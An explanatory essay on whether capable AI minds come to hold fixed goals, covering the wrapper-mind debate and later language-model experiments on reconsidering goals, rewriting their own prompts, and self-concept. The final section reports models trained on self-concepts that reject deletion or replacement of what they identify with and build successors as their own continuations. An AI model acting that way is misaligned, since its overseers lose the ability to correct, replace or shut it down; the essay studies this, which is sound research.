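Benson-Tilsen concluded that it may be hard to avoid minds that devote all their abilities to one unchanging goal. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had called these "wrapper-minds" in 2022 and asked why so many alignment researchers expected them. In a wrapper-mind, an outer process pursues one final goal and decides when to use each ability. The abilities may have their own aims, such as winning at chess, but nothing they learn can change the final goal.

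People's goals seem to change as they get older, unlike a wrapper-mind's. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of magnetic materials at thirty, and people often welcome such changes. A wrapper-mind would use the thirty-year-old's abilities, and eventually far greater ones, to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might realise that the idea was confused, but it would not want to improve it.

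The usual argument for goal preservation explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it. As nostalgebraist pointed out, it does not explain why an agent would acquire a fixed goal. Humans gained abilities far beyond those of other apes without one, so great ability does not seem to require it. Whether capable minds need fixed goals matters because people may be able to reason with a mind whose goals can change, and such a mind might be unsure of its own values.

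An agent whose highest-level goal is fixed can still change what it tries to do. In a proposal associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an agent always aims to do what people want, but it is uncertain what that is and treats their behaviour as evidence. It may fetch coffee today and stop tomorrow after learning that nobody wanted any. Such an agent could still learn from conversation, so the danger nostalgebraist described depends on what the goal leaves open as well as on whether it is fixed.

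### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view. On that view, goals start out unstable, and some process makes them more stable over time, because an agent with more stable goals tends to be more powerful and better at steering the future. The process might be self-modification, evolution or the training of a neural network.

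He gave the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things. Once she is capable enough, human Alice will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals, since both would prefer that to constantly undoing each other's work.

The workshop could have the same problem if one program ran it by day to make paperclips and another ran it by night to make staples. Suppose each spends three hours of its twelve-hour shift repairing the other's sabotage, then makes ten items an hour for the remaining nine. They make 90 paperclips and 90 staples a day. If both adopt the goal of making equal numbers of each, the sabotage stops and they make 120 of each. This outcome is better by both original goals, although neither program keeps its original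 goal.

This argument works only if each program cares about what happens during the other's shift. If the day program cared only about its own output by six o'clock, it would gain nothing from sabotaging the night program and would have no reason to seek a compromise. Similarly, the eight-year-old who loves spaceships does not usually regard her future self as a rival. Bensinger therefore has to show that an advanced mind's changing goals would each concern the long-term future and so compete. Otherwise he has assumed that the mind is strategic at every moment and shown only that its strategy would become more unified.

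*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two people who disagree about this, separates the claim that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts from the claim that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection. One participant accepts that a capable system can pursue goals effectively, but thinks those goals may depend on its situation. The other replies that such a system is unstable. The example of the two shifts suggests that context-dependent goals are unstable when they compete, but it gives no reason to think they are unstable when each goal concerns only its own context.

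Bensinger's other route, selection, does not require the agent to reflect. An agent that pursues one goal for fifty years may gain more control over resources than one that changes its goal every week. But training selects for whatever scores well on the training tasks. If those tasks last an hour, keeping a goal for fifty years has no advantage over keeping it for an hour. One commenter thought that any general tendency towards fixed goals would be tiny compared with the effect of the data and objectives developers choose. Bensinger's case is stronger for systems that run for a long time and compete for resources after training.

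*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, an agent that lets its goals change is not necessarily making a mistake. The argument would not refute Bensinger's point about selection, because that point depends on how much influence agents gain, not on how rational they are.

nostalgebraist would have to show that minds can go on changing their goals at much higher levels of ability. Humans are weak evidence for this, because they cannot easily edit their own motives. He would also have to show that a mind without a fixed goal would not build a mind that has one. Another commenter expected minds without fixed goals to eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe more efficiently, and thought this could even be good if the goals were right. The original mind could then stay as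 it was while the wrapper-mind controlled what happened next.

Goals that keep changing are not necessarily safe either. One commenter, replying to nostalgebraist, noted that a mind with no coherent overall goal would still want things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources. The commenter also gave a version of the methodological argument for studying stable minds, and claimed that an agent is reflectively stable only if its behaviour is consistent with optimising a goal function, but added that this is "very much not a theorem and is hopefully false" and pointed to satisficers as a reason for doubt.

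Satisficers do not refute the claim, because they are not reflectively stable either. A better counterexample would be an agent that has no single goal and rejects every successor that has one. An agent with a rule against all new code is a trivial case, because a useful counterexample must be able to improve itself.

One writer proposed a middle position in which a mind has many values, each active in different situations. When it meets a new situation, it may adopt a new value and then test it against the old ones. For example, a person who believes in keeping promises and being kind may take up utilitarianism to choose between charities, then limit or revise it after noticing what it would imply about promises. The writer thought such a mind would keep revising its values much as people do when they study moral philosophy. He also expected that if its values bargained with one another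 well enough, the mind would eventually act as if it had a single utility function.

### Testing whether language models reconsider their goals

In 2024 James Lucassen and three colleagues tried to test part of this debate in experiments on language models. Their paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, starts from the counterfactual priority change criterion, the rule that an agent should reconsider its plans whenever doing so would change what it does next. If the workshop's fast machine jams for good, an agent following this rule would reconsider how to fill the paperclip order. It could also reconsider its reasons for following the manager's instructions.

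Lucassen and colleagues identify two risk factors: the agent reconsiders its plans according to the criterion, and it has high-level preferences that it would change if it examined them. They do not expect real systems to follow the criterion exactly, because replanning from every level at every step would be slow, but they expect more capable systems to come closer to it.

They tested the first risk factor on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Each model had to solve quadratic equations by trying factoring first and using the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the written solutions at regular intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would recommend a change exactly when it switched methods. GPT-4 recommended changing much more often just before it switched. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern, and its written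 reasoning contained many errors.

The measurement depended substantially on how the question was worded, and the experimenters had no principled way to choose a wording. They intended to use only equations that could not be factored, but both of the solutions they print involve equations that can be. For example, 2x² − 32x + 78 equals 2(x − 3)(x − 13). GPT-3.5-turbo had already found the correct roots of this equation when it recommended trying another method, so the decision to switch was a mistake in this case.

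For the second risk factor, the experimenters had the same two models choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. They looked for cycles in these preferences and asked each model whether it wanted to remove them. Across 50 randomly chosen sets of six cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles on average than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also chose to remove a cycle every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

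Lucassen and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them. But the cards are only a means of winning the game. A player who notices a cycle has found a mistake in their judgement of which cards help them win, and can correct it without giving up any final goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 preferred consistent judgements than that it would reconsider its reasons for following instructions.

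A third experiment tested how well models adapt their choices to new information. GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of GPT-4 chose repeatedly among three levers, whose payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. None of the models reliably settled on the best lever. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and the GPT-4 versions showed no clear ranking. All the models are now several generations old, and the findings are described in the study as very preliminary.

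In later discussions, people disagreed about whether thinking about a goal would lead a language model to change it. One commenter pointed out that people can question why they get thirsty but cannot stop getting thirsty. Developers train models very heavily to follow instructions, so that tendency may be just as hard to reason away. Someone replied that hunger strikers do override a basic drive, and that a model might change its conduct by reinterpreting its goal. A model whose goal is to follow instructions might, for instance, conclude that it does not have to follow everyone's, which would change whom it obeys but not its stated goal.

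### Models that rewrite their own prompts

Later experiments gave models something closer to self-modification. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in trial conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others its goal was to make itself happier or better. Each model made nine runs, usually with a limit of 20 versions.

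| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the assignment. Even so, the model declared itself finished in 15 of the 18 runs without an assigned goal, compared with 7 of the 18 runs that asked for improvement. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions without the model stopping. Its prompts stayed at around 200 to 300 words, but about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each were new. GPT-4o described one revision as a remarkable evolution, though it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles.

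All six models kept putting honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values lasted even through the run of 101 versions. They may have lasted because the same underlying network wrote every version in a run. If that network tends to write about honesty, the word will keep returning whether or not one prompt passes it on to the next. The result therefore may not show that values can survive repeated self-modification. A model that could change its own network would be a harder test. Stroganov measured only what the prompts contained, not whether the models became more or less honest.

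Stopping is weak evidence of stability too. A model that stops after one or two versions may have found a prompt that it would always endorse, or it may have set a high standard for making changes. Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave a lack of evidence for further improvement as its reason for stopping. This resembles a searcher, under the stopping rules discussed earlier, that has found nothing clearly better. It tells us little about what the model would do if it found a more effective prompt with different values.

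### What a model takes itself to be

A model's resistance to change may also depend on what it identifies with. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it meant the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. The statements explained when this self would continue or end, but the researchers removed anything that expressed a wish to survive or implied that ending was bad.

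The trained models then chose between options in hypothetical situations. In one, a maintainer proposed to replace or delete the thing the model identified with. In another, the model could accept being shut down and having an identical copy take over its work. In a third, the model configured a more capable successor, which could be a continuation of the model, answer to it or follow the human operator.

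| What "I" refers to | Increase in rejecting its loss, in percentage points | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Builds the successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 74% | 11% |
| Running process | 52 | 11% | 10% |
| Model family | 27 | 74% | 48% |
| Goal | 8 | 95% | 44% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 43% |
| Nothing specified (untrained) | – | 47% | 4% |

The models protected what they had learned to identify with, and mostly became no more protective of anything else. Those that identified with their goal nearly always accepted a shutdown if a copy would continue pursuing it. A paperclip maximiser would make the same choice, since its goal does not depend on which machine makes the paperclips. But the models that identified with their goal became only slightly more likely to reject a change to it, so the training did not make them protect their goal reliably.

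The results suggest how a system might come to favour its own continuation without anyone giving it that aim, which is relevant to the unexplained second premise of Benson-Tilsen's argument. The models may have learned this attitude from the human writing in their original training data, where people usually treat their own death as something to avoid. Hao and Ho also mention earlier work in which training models only to claim to be conscious changed their preferences about shutdown, monitoring and the deletion of their weights.

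When the models could adjust a successor's training data, they favoured their own idea of the self in 67 to 88 per cent of responses, depending on the version. This is well short of reflective stability. If a model that identifies with its goal passed on this idea 77 per cent of the time, and its choice always determined what its successor believed, the chance of five successive generations all passing it on would be about 27 per cent.

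The answers also depended heavily on the options available. When untrained models could give the operator control of the successor, they did so 96 per cent of the time. In another scenario, where no option mentioned the operator, they chose to have the successor keep their preferences rather than receive different ones in about 98 per cent of responses. All of these were single choices in imagined situations, and the models had no means of carrying them out. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, with a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test whether the effects would survive further training.
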